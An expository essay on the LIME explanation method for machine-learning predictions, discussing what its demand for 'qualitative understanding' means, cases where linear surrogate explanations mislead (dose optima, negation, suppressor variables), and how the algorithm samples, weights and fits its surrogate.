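# LIME's demand that explanations give a qualitative understanding of how inputs relate to predictions, and its limits

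## The demand LIME makes of an explanation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it at the University of Washington in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and released the code as an open-source package. Given a model and an input, LIME returns a short list of parts of the input, each with a number for how much it counted for or against the prediction.

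The models are mostly classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories: an email into spam or not spam, a patient into flu or no flu. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the sorting rules by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit examples whose categories people already know. The *instance* is the single case whose prediction someone wants explained. The *response* is the model's output for that instance, usually a probability for each category. It is a fact about the model, and is easy to confuse with a fact about the patient, such as having flu. A *black box* is a model that the person explaining it can query (feed in an input, read off the response) without looking inside. Sometimes the inside is secret, but more often anyone can look and it doesn't help. For example, one of the models that Ribeiro and colleagues explain is a random forest, which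 pools the outputs of 1,000 separate decision trees.

### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Ribeiro and colleagues set out to solve two problems of trust. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a single prediction, and whoever runs the hospital has to decide whether to use the model at all. The usual evidence for the second decision is held-out accuracy, which developers measure by training the model on some of the labelled examples and counting how often it is right about the rest. This works as long as the held-out examples resemble the cases that will turn up in real use, but often they don't.

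The paper's main example is a classifier that distinguishes posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a widely used collection of posts to internet discussion groups. It classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belong to the atheism class. The held-out posts have the same headers, so the shortcut works on them too. The blog post *LIME*, from April 2016, describes a similar classifier with 92.4% accuracy. "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test posts, and only two of those were in the Christianity class.

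Ribeiro and colleagues tested the original classifier on new data by collecting 819 web pages for each class. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then removed many of the misleading words from the training data by hand and trained a second version. It reached 69.0% on the web pages but scored lower than the original on the held-out posts, at 88.6%. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

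A model can also go wrong because its data contains leaked information that will be missing or meaningless later. In one case the paper cites, a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the right answer in both the training and validation data. Or the developer may measure the wrong thing, as when a recommender that exploits clickbait scores well on accuracy but drives readers away.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a more dangerous case. In the mid-1990s a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. One of the models learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This pattern was present in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was good enough to bring their death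 rate below that of other patients. Measuring accuracy on held-out patients cannot expose the problem, because those patients got the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried because nobody could tell what similar problems the networks contained.

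### The flu example

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the kind of explanation they want with an imaginary patient. A model predicts that the patient has the flu, and LIME picks out three items from the record, each with a relative weight. "Sneeze" and "headache" appear in green because they contribute to the prediction, while "no fatigue" appears in red because it is evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with what she already knows about flu. If the patient's ID number were at the top, she would know to reject the prediction without understanding how the model computes it.

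Green and red show how each item affected the model's response. "Headache" in green means that the headache in this record raised the model's probability of flu. In the pneumonia project, an explanation that listed asthma as evidence of low risk would have described the model accurately, but a doctor who took it for medical advice might have sent an asthmatic home. So the list is useful to a reader who brings outside knowledge to it, as Ribeiro and colleagues intend. An explanation can also cite the absence of something, as the item "no fatigue" does.

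### The wording of the criterion

Ribeiro and colleagues' first requirement is that an explanation be interpretable, meaning that it must "provide qualitative understanding between the input variables and the response". The phrase is missing the noun "relationship", which appears in their definition of explaining a prediction. They define it as presenting text or images that give "qualitative understanding of the relationship between the instance's components" and the model's prediction, where the components are things like the words of a document or patches of an image.

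The two formulations differ slightly. "The response" and "the model's prediction" mean the same thing; an earlier draft of the criterion had "the resulting predicted response value", which makes clear that it concerns the model and not the disease. But "input variables" and "components" are different. A component is something this instance has, such as this patient's headache, whereas a variable can take other values, so to understand how it relates to the response one would also want to know about patients without headaches. The draft went further by referring to "joint values of input variables", meaning how inputs act in combination, but the final version omits "joint". Ribeiro and colleagues don't define "qualitative" in either place, and readers can take it in several ways.

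"Why Should I Trust You?" qualifies its demand for qualitative understanding. Interpretability has to take the user's limitations into account, so the inputs in the explanation may need to differ from the features the model uses. What counts as interpretable also depends on the audience.

### Linear models, gradients and additive models

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from the user's limitations that a linear model, a gradient or an additive model "may or may not be interpretable", though many people treat these as the standard examples of readable mathematics. The objection is mostly about size. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight.

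A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The LIME paper here cites *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), which explains a prediction through the contributions of individual feature values. A reader can see at a glance which words contributed most when there are only six words and six weights. But when every word in a long document has a weight, the prediction may be the sum of a great many small contributions, with no words standing out.

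For the gradient, the LIME paper cites *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). If p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class at input x, the explanation of an instance is the gradient of p at that point, a list with one slope for each feature. A positive slope means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, a negative slope means that it would lower it, and the size of the slope gives the strength of the effect. These explanations are very easy to read on a classic dataset of irises, which has four measurements per flower. They show that *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor*, and that *Iris virginica* has larger ones. But the list is always as long as the input, so a text classifier with a vocabulary of 20,000 words would yield 20,000 slopes.

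Ribeiro and colleagues also object that gradients are hard to interpret when the model is confident, because they are then close to zero. In logistic regression, the gradient for each feature is its weight times p(1 − p), a factor that falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The objection is weaker in this simple case because every entry shrinks by the same factor, which preserves the signs and ranking of the features. But the reader loses the sense of scale, because every feature seems to matter little even though the model is nearly certain.

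The additive model best illustrates "may or may not", because Caruana and colleagues built two of them. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' values, β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, and theirs also include terms for some pairs of features. Their pneumonia model has 56 terms, and they would show a doctor all of them as graphs. They then used the same method to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. That model has more than 4,000 terms, and instead of presenting it whole they showed the top six terms for each of three patients. For one patient, with a predicted probability of 93%, four of the six terms counted earlier hospital stays. The patient had had 40, 19 of them in the past year. They concede that six terms "cannot tell the full story". The two models have the same mathematical form, but a reader could take in only the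 smaller one as a whole.

### Readable inputs and different readers

A short explanation can still be useless if the reader can't interpret its inputs. Many text models turn each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The individual numbers mean nothing to a person, so a linear model with weights on three of them would be short but uninformative. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore let the explanation use different inputs from the model's features. They call these inputs an *interpretable representation*, a set of yes/no values such as "this word is present" or "this patch of the image is visible". The model itself still uses embeddings or pixels. Someone has to choose the interpretable representation, and a poor choice can hide what the model responds to.

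Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) discuss this dependence on the audience most fully in a companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. A user with statistical training may be able to read a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached), while a linear model suits a layman better. One user wants only the evidence for a prediction, someone debugging the model also wants the evidence against it, and a third wants to know what the model would have done had some feature been different. The length users will tolerate also varies, even for a single type of explanation. The paper cites a survey by Alex Freitas in which one user found 41 rules overwhelming and another patiently worked through 29,050.

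If this is right, nobody can call an explanation interpretable without saying who will read it. The criterion sets no maximum number of features, and could not sensibly set one. An algorithm meant to satisfy the criterion can count the weights in an explanation but has no access to the person reading them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the quantity that LIME keeps low as a measure of complexity "as opposed to" interpretability, and they leave the limit to the user. Finding out whether people understand the resulting lists requires studies with people.

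### Fidelity, model-agnosticism and the global view

An explanation can be easy to understand and still be made up, so Ribeiro and colleagues also demand *local fidelity*: the explanation must correspond to how the model behaves near the instance. They don't ask for complete faithfulness, which would usually take a full description of the model. The explanation also doesn't have to hold for instances unlike the one it explains. O'Reilly's *Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language account of the method, illustrates this with the flu patient, whose three symptoms may represent the model well for similar patients but probably don't for all patients.

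The features that matter near one point can differ from those that matter overall, as a toy problem from Baehrens and colleagues shows. A model uses two coordinates to separate points inside a right-angled triangle from points outside it. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but close to either of the two shorter sides, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. A ranking of features for the whole model would be correct but would mislead someone asking about a point near one of those sides.

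The explainer must also be *model-agnostic*, meaning that it must work for any model by treating it as a black box. Many of the best classifiers are not readable, and a model-agnostic method will also work on models that nobody has built yet. In the companion piece, Ribeiro and colleagues add that a company can replace its model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and a developer can compare two very different models in the same terms. They also grant that where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however well one explains it. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model instead of explaining a black box, and on the pneumonia data it scored 0.857 on the ranking scale, slightly above a random forest's 0.846.

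These demands account for the words "local", "interpretable" and "model-agnostic" in LIME's name. The last demand, a *global perspective*, is not part of the name. An explanation of one prediction can help a doctor with one patient, but it is weak evidence for deciding whether to deploy the model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore propose showing the user a small set of explained instances, which a companion procedure, SP-LIME, picks to cover the important features without repetition. This set may still puzzle the user because, as they admit, a flexible model may use the same feature in different ways depending on the other features, so two explanations can conflict even though each is right about its own instance.

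## What counts as qualitative understanding

Because the LIME paper doesn't define "qualitative", it is unclear what the doctor in the flu example should understand after reading the list. There are at least five possibilities. She might learn only which items in the record affected the response, such as sneezing but not the patient's postcode (relevance). She might learn which way each item pushed the response (direction), or which one pushed hardest (ranking). She might learn how the response changes over the whole range of an input (shape), such as whether the probability of flu climbs steadily with body temperature, jumps at 38 degrees, rises and then falls, or depends on temperature only when the patient also has a cough. Or she might be able to predict roughly what the model would output for a different record, without doing any arithmetic (foresight).

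A list of weighted items in two colours shows relevance, direction and ranking, and people who use such lists at work look for all three. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who worked with LIME and similar tools. Asked when two explanations of the same prediction disagree, 21 mentioned differences in the set of top features, 19 in the sign of each contribution and 18 in the order. Twenty-four thought that the numbers were not comparable from one method to another. These users therefore read the explanations qualitatively, in that they mostly ignore the exact values. But the interviews are weak evidence about what users would want if they could have it, because they could only compare what the tools show, and the tools don't show the shape of the relationship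 between an input and the prediction.

In *Qualitative or Quantitative*, the mathematician René Thom gives a reason to care about the shape of a curve. He describes a theorist choosing between two theories of a phenomenon, one whose curve is numerically closer to the measurements and one whose curve is further off but has the same shape as they do. Thom bets that the theorist will keep the second, as the better clue to the mechanism, though he concedes that the example proves nothing. An older line of work in artificial intelligence also uses "qualitative" for more than a plus or minus sign. In *A Framework for a Qualitative Physics*, Brown and de Kleer count equilibrium, oscillation and feedback among the qualitative terms, which people can grasp intuitively even though the usual definitions are quantitative.

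Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, moved towards judging understanding by how well people can predict a model's behaviour. Their 2016 companion paper on model-agnosticism already ties a user's trust to how well the user can "understand and predict" what the model does. Later that year, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) put accurate human prediction of a model's behaviour at the core of interpretable machine learning. It breaks this down into coverage (how often people think they can predict the model), precision (how often they are then right) and effort. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) adds that people hardly understand a model if they keep thinking they know what it will do and keep getting it wrong, so a reader's feeling of having understood is not enough.

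### The de Regt and Dieks test

Philosophers of science had already proposed a version of foresight as a test of understanding. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) wanted a criterion of intelligibility that would fit how scientists of different periods worked. In its current wording, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can picture faster molecules hitting the walls of a sealed container, and so can tell, without calculating by how much, that heating the gas will raise the pressure. The idea goes back to Werner Heisenberg, who wrote in 1927 that we understand a physical theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all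 simple cases and have checked that applying it never leads to contradictions (recounted in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, 2024).

The test separates understanding from mere access to correct answers. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would still want to grasp how the predictions come about. Anyone who can query a black box model is in the same position, because they can find its response to a changed record by running it. The test requires them to predict that response without running the model. Krenn and colleagues chose this theory of understanding partly because it can be applied experimentally, by looking at what people can do with an idea.

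Access to a model's inner workings doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen et al., 2026) describes astrophysicists who simulate a star from known physical laws. Although they chose the equations and assumptions themselves, they may not see how a given assumption shaped the result. They understand the simulation when they can recognise its characteristic consequences, which some do by picturing how the star evolves and others by following a derivation.

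Applying this test to LIME requires two caveats. De Regt and colleagues treat it as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and as suited mainly to quantitative theories, so an explanation that fails it might still be intelligible. They also hold that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, is internally consistent, and fits the observations.

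LIME has much the same structure. The phenomenon is the black box's behaviour near the instance. The theory is the *surrogate*, the simple model (usually linear) that LIME fits to that behaviour, whose *coefficients* are the numbers on the doctor's list. Intelligibility corresponds to the demand for interpretability, and empirical adequacy to local fidelity. A surrogate with six coefficients is almost automatically intelligible, since anyone can see that removing a word with a large positive coefficient lowers the total. But this gives foresight about the surrogate, and about the black box only as far as the two behave alike. Three simple models show how differently the five readings can fare.

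### A dose with an optimum

Suppose a model uses the dose d of a drug, in milligrams, to predict a patient's chance of recovery as 0.9 − 0.0002(d − 50)². The predicted chance is 90% at 50 mg, 82% at 30 or 70 mg, and 40% at 0 or 100 mg.

A little more of the drug raises the response for a patient at 30 mg and lowers it for a patient at 70 mg, so the direction of the effect depends on the patient. Both statements are correct, but generalising from either is dangerous. A reader who learns from the first patient that more is better will expect a dose of 90 mg to do better than 82%, but the model's output there is 58%.

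Even whether an input counts as relevant can depend on the patient and the method. At exactly 50 mg the slope is zero, so a method that measures the effect of small changes would omit the dose from the list of relevant inputs for a patient on this ideal dose, although halving it would make that patient's prediction 12.5 percentage points worse. The dose's rank could also change, from first for a patient on 10 mg to last for one on 50 mg.

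Turning the dose into a yes/no input, such as "between 40 and 60 mg", puts it back on the list. This input would have a positive coefficient, because the response is lower on average outside the range. But the coefficient would also be positive if the curve climbed to 40 mg and then stayed level, and a doctor thinking of raising the dose to 90 mg needs to know which curve it is. She could tell from a description of the shape, such as "rises to about 50 mg, then falls". This description contains almost no mathematics, is no longer than a typical list, and lets a reader foresee the effect of most changes without calculating.

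### An exclusive-or

An exclusive-or is a rule that depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Negation in English is close to this. For example, a model might classify film reviews as positive if they contain "good" or "not bad", and as negative if they contain "bad" or "not good". If every review contains either "good" or "bad", a review is negative exactly when it contains either "not" or "bad" but not both.

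Both inputs are as relevant as an input can be, because switching either one always flips the response, but neither consistently pushes it in one direction. Of the two possible reviews that contain "not", one is positive and one is negative, and the same is true of the two without it. The reviews with and without "bad" split in the same way. A linear model fitted to all four reviews with equal weight has two zero coefficients and outputs 0.5 for everything. Ranking the inputs produces a tie. The shape reading can handle this case only if it covers how each input's effect depends on the other, because a separate curve for each input would be flat.

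An explanation of a single sentence can look reasonable and still mislead. In the companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although, as they point out, only the two words together are responsible for the prediction. The weights are defensible for this sentence, but a reader who concludes from them that "bad" generally raises the score has misunderstood the model.

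*Anchors* criticizes LIME for this problem, using two sentences in which the word "not" has different effects. Nothing in LIME's explanation of one sentence shows the reader that it doesn't apply to the other. Ribeiro and colleagues propose instead a rule that fixes the prediction, with high probability, whatever else the input contains. For example, if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts positive. This rule doesn't rank the words or give either one a separate direction, but the reader can use it to tell what the model will probably predict for any sentence it covers, without adding up weights. Where the rule doesn't apply, she knows that she can't tell. Knowing the direction of each word's effect, which LIME's explanation provides, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for anticipating the model's predictions.

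### A suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the hardest case. Let the outcome z be either +1 or −1. The model receives two measurements, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise independent of z. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the outcome perfectly. If z is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3, and the model outputs 1. A model given only x₂ could do no better than guess. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor because it improves the prediction but carries no information about the outcome on its own.

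Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need to use the patient's age to remove the part of the reading unrelated to the disease.

The coefficient of x₂ in the simple model is −1. This correctly describes the model's response, because adding one to x₂ and leaving x₁ alone lowers the output by one. It would be wrong to read the coefficient as a link between x₂ and the outcome, because cases with a high x₂ are no more likely to be negative than any others. Wilming and colleagues cite a proof that LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's own weights when the black box is linear and the perturbations (altered copies of the instance) follow a certain random scheme. In that case, LIME gives a suppressor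 such as x₂ a non-zero coefficient.

Wilming and colleagues consider this a failure, because on their definition an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues add that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so importance is whatever the algorithm reports. The criticism is only partly right, because Ribeiro and colleagues ask for an understanding of how inputs relate to the response, and an explanation that left out x₂ would fail that standard. But in the flu example, a doctor checks the list against what she knows about the disease. If she sees age counted as evidence against a disease that she knows is unrelated to age, she may reject a good model. Haufe and colleagues raise the same problem for hiring, where a non-zero weight on the applicant's sex could mean that the model exploits it or that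 the model is removing its influence from other inputs. A regulator would want to treat these two models very differently.

Ranking inputs by weight can also mislead. Wilming and colleagues analyse a more general version in which the noise in the two inputs is partly correlated. The best weight for the suppressor is then c·s₁/s₂ times the weight for the informative input, with the opposite sign, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in x₁ and x₂, and c is the correlation. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large, and a reader might think it more than twice as important. The difference depends partly on units, since measuring x₂ on a coarser scale would also raise its weight. If each input is first divided by its own standard deviation, the suppressor always ranks below the informative input in this example, though it can come close.

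A reader's ability to predict the output depends on what kind of change they have in mind. Editing only the entry for x₂ changes the output, but if the noise itself increases, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same. In the medical example, an older patient will probably have a different blood pressure too, so more than the age field changes. A reader who knows the correct coefficient can therefore still predict wrongly for the next patient.

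Knowing the shape of the model's response doesn't help either. The response is linear in both inputs, so a linear surrogate can reproduce it exactly, but the reader still doesn't know that x₁ contains x₂, which is a fact about the data. The useful explanation would be "the model subtracts x₂ because x₂ is the noise in x₁", and nobody can learn that x₂ is the noise in x₁ by querying the black box.

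Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose a method called PatternLocal in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. It starts from the coefficients of a surrogate such as LIME's, then measures how each input varies with the surrogate's output across real cases near the instance. In the simple example, x₂ doesn't vary with x₁ − x₂, so its score is zero. They also tried a harder problem that combines a suppressor with an exclusive-or. Two inputs hold signals mixed with noise, the label depends on whether the signals have the same sign, and a third input is the noise alone. LIME assigned the third input substantial importance, and PatternLocal assigned it almost none. In their formula for the local slope, the noise input's weight is proportional to the difference between the two signals, so it is positive for some instances and negative for others.

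PatternLocal needs representative training data, which a user who can only query the model may not have. Its zero would also mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when only the entry for x₂ changes. The right number depends on what the user wants to know, which the phrase "qualitative understanding" doesn't specify.

### Fidelity, plausibility and causes

Interpretability and fidelity are separate demands, and they can conflict because the usual measures of fidelity don't account for shape. For example, one imitation of the dose curve from 0 to 100 mg might be a flat line at the curve's average, about 73%, while another has exactly the right peak in the right place but lies 20 percentage points too low throughout. The flat line has the smaller mean squared error (0.022 against 0.040), but anyone who relied on it would think that the dose doesn't matter, and Thom's theorist would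 choose the peaked curve. LIME also measures misfit by squared error.

A plausible explanation may not describe the model accurately. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. The interviewee would trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second. Ribeiro and colleagues want people to use an explanation this way once they know that it describes the model. But plausibility can't show which of two conflicting explanations describes the model, because if the model had learned something absurd about bankruptcy, the absurd explanation would be accurate. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was such a case. Experts may also reject a correct explanation because, as Haufe and colleagues note, a model may use a complex pattern that nobody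 knows about yet.

The causal relation in a LIME explanation holds between the entries in the record and the model's output. Deleting "sneeze" from a patient's record lowers the model's probability of flu, but stopping the patient from sneezing doesn't treat the flu. Haufe and colleagues warn against confusing the model's output with the real outcome when explanations recommend changes, such as telling a loan applicant to raise their salary. Following that advice may change the model's output without changing the chance that the applicant repays. None of this violates the LIME paper's criterion, which doesn't require causal knowledge of the world.

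### Why brevity stands in for understanding

An algorithm can't minimise misunderstanding directly, so LIME penalises complexity instead. It looks for the surrogate with the lowest sum of misfit and a complexity penalty, and Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish this complexity from interpretability. The penalty might be the depth of a decision tree or, for a linear surrogate, the number of non-zero coefficients. In their text experiments it is a cap of K words. A person makes the inputs readable by choosing the interpretable representation before the algorithm runs. LIME therefore enforces its demand for qualitative understanding only by proxy, through short lists and readable inputs.

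The three hard cases show how loose the proxy is. A list containing "not" and "bad", a list containing x₁ and x₂, and a list of two words that each raise the score wherever they occur all receive the same penalty, because each has two entries. Yet only the last lets a reader predict the model's output on new inputs with any reliability. Shortening a list can also make it worse. If the suppressor has the larger coefficient and the cap allows only one entry, the reader may see an input unrelated to the outcome without the other input that would explain its role. Haufe and colleagues point out more generally that sparsity alone doesn't rule out suppressors. In the dose case, a longer explanation would help, since three bands (low, middle, high) take up more room than one slope but reveal the peak.

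In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly use the length of a rule as a proxy for effort. Precision, meaning how often people are right when they think they can predict the model, is a separate quantity. It can't be found by counting coefficients and has to be measured on people.

Ribeiro and colleagues have a good defence. If interpretability depends on the reader, no formula based only on the explanation could capture it, so it makes sense to control what one can and leave the rest to the audience. The philosophers' test supports them, because it also refers to particular scientists in a particular context. *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses that on this account standards of intelligibility can vary between scientific communities. De Regt and colleagues add that this doesn't make intelligibility a matter of taste, because once the context is fixed, one can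 test objectively whether the people in it recognise the consequences. A cap on length is therefore a reasonable place to start, but a designer who leaves the rest to the audience should still test whether that audience can recognise the consequences.

Haufe and colleagues, though critics, agree that a regulator, a physician and a developer need different things, and that no single explanation can serve all of them. They object to the order of work, and want researchers to find out what a given group needs to know, then state it as a formal problem, and only then design an algorithm. In the LIME paper, the algorithm comes first. K could in principle be "as big as the user can handle", but the experiments use one constant value.

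The defence works for the length of the list and the choice of vocabulary, which one can adjust to the reader, but not for the kind of surrogate. The general formulation allows decision trees, and a tree two levels deep can represent an exclusive-or exactly, but Ribeiro and colleagues use only linear models for the rest of the paper. A linear surrogate gives each input one signed number, so even a doctor with a degree in statistics can't tell from the number for the dose that the prediction peaks at 50 mg.

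## How LIME builds an explanation

The signed numbers in a LIME explanation are regression coefficients. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the instance, records the black box's output for each copy, and fits a linear surrogate to those outputs. The meaning of the coefficients depends heavily on how LIME alters the copies and how much weight it gives each one.

### The interpretable representation

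Ribeiro and colleagues write x for the instance as the black box receives it, for example as word embeddings or a grid of pixel colours. They write x′ for the interpretable representation, a string of ones and zeros with one position for each word or image patch. A 1 means the part is present, and a 0 means LIME has removed it, so the unaltered instance is a string of ones.

For text, switching a word off means deleting it. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the software deletes every occurrence at once, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, all ten disappear. For images, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Deleting a patch would leave a hole, so LIME fills it with a single colour. The original paper used grey, but according to *What does LIME really see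 in images?* (2021), the software's default is the patch's own average colour. LIME turns each string of ones and zeros back into a text or an image before feeding it to the black box.

For text and images, LIME varies the input only by removing parts of it. Each altered copy of a review contains only words from the original, so if the review doesn't contain "terrible", the surrogate has no coefficient for it. The explanation therefore doesn't show how the black box would respond to an added word.

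### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of x as the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the black box, and f(z) is its response to a perturbation z, usually the probability of one category. If there are several categories, LIME explains each one separately. G is the family of surrogates under consideration, and g is a member of it. L measures how badly g imitates f near the instance, with πₓ deciding what counts as near, and Ω measures how complex g is. For linear surrogates the misfit is

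L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

For each perturbation, LIME gives the black box a text or image z and gives the surrogate the corresponding string z′. It squares the difference between their outputs, multiplies the square by the perturbation's *proximity weight* πₓ(z), and adds up the results.

The paper's experiments involve little trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, although the objective adds a term for each. The complexity term, Ω, is zero for any surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for all others. A surrogate with K + 1 non-zero coefficients is therefore ruled out however well it fits, and within that limit, a surrogate with two gets no advantage over one with six for being simpler.

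### Sampling

A review with 50 different words has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, about a quadrillion, so LIME uses a sample. For text, the software chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, then picks that many at random. It makes 5,000 perturbations by default. The blog post *LIME* uses the sentence "I hate this movie", whose perturbations include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". If the response drops whenever "hate" is missing and hardly changes otherwise, the regression will give "hate" a large coefficient. For images, the software gives each patch a 50% chance of being hidden.

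Both schemes remove about half of the instance on average, so many perturbations are nothing like the original. Because the explanation is supposed to be local, LIME relies on proximity weights to discount them.

Most of the computing time goes into querying the black box. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

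### The proximity kernel

The function that turns distance into weight is called a kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential one,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the *kernel width*. A perturbation at distance zero has a weight of 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 2σ it is 0.02. A small kernel width therefore confines the fit to close copies of the instance, while with a very large one every perturbation counts almost equally.

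For text, D is the cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two lists of numbers. LIME represents the original text as a list of ones, so the distance to a perturbed copy is 1 − √(1 − s), where s is the share of words deleted. With the software's default settings, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has a weight of 0.02. The distance doesn't depend on which words are deleted, so a copy without "the" is exactly as close to the original as a copy without "not", even if deleting "not" reverses the meaning. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width.

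### Choosing K inputs

Finding the best surrogate with at most K coefficients would mean trying every set of K words. With 50 words and K = 6, there are almost 16 million sets. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients. If the penalty is heavy enough, every coefficient is zero. LIME then lowers the penalty, which brings inputs into the formula, strongest first, and stops when there are K.

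Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so LIME uses it only to select the K inputs. It then fits new coefficients to those inputs by weighted least squares, which minimises L with no penalty. The released software instead uses ridge regression, which has a small penalty, but Mardaoui and Garreau show that the penalty is negligible with 5,000 perturbations.

A reader can use the explanation to predict how the classifier's output will change when words are removed. In the blog post's newsgroup example, the classifier gave a post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the coefficients of "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. Subtracting both gives 0.31, which is close to the classifier's output when the two words are deleted. An explanation should allow this kind of prediction, but the subtraction works only if the effects of the two words are additive.

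### "Not bad" by hand

Suppose a review contains the words "not bad", and consider only these two words. The black box gives the review a positive score of 0.8. With only "not" the score is 0.6, with only "bad" it is 0.1, and with neither it is 0.7. Let each deleted word multiply the proximity weight by a number a between 0 and 1, where a smaller a means a smaller neighbourhood. There are only four versions, so LIME can fit the surrogate to all of them without sampling, counting each once.

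Because the weights multiply, the least-squares coefficient of a word is simply the weighted average score of the versions with the word minus that of the versions without it. For "bad" this is

(0.8 + 0.1a)/(1 + a) − (0.6 + 0.7a)/(1 + a) = (0.2 − 0.6a)/(1 + a),

and the same calculation for "not" gives (0.7 − 0.1a)/(1 + a). At a = 0.1, "bad" has a coefficient of +0.13 and "not" has +0.63. At a = 1, where all four versions count equally, "bad" has −0.20 and "not" has +0.30. So the first list says that "bad" made the review look more positive, and the second says that it made the review look more negative. The black box and the review are the same in both.

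The coefficient of "bad" changes sign because the formula averages two opposite effects. Adding "bad" raises the score by 0.2 in versions that contain "not" and lowers it by 0.6 in versions that don't, and these effects are weighted in the ratio 1 to a. When a is small, LIME mostly compares versions that keep "not", so the coefficient is positive. At a = 1/3 the two effects cancel, and "bad" appears to be irrelevant.

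| Words left | Black box | Proximity weight | Surrogate at a = 0.1 | Surrogate at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| "not" | 0.6 | a | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | a | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.7 | a² | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Each surrogate is the best linear fit for its own weights, but no choice of weights could make a linear surrogate match all four scores. If each word adds a fixed amount, the scores for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as the scores for the two single words. The black box's scores add up to 1.5 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. To reproduce them, the surrogate would need coefficients of −0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "bad", and +0.8 for a third input, "both words are present", which a list of single-word coefficients cannot include.

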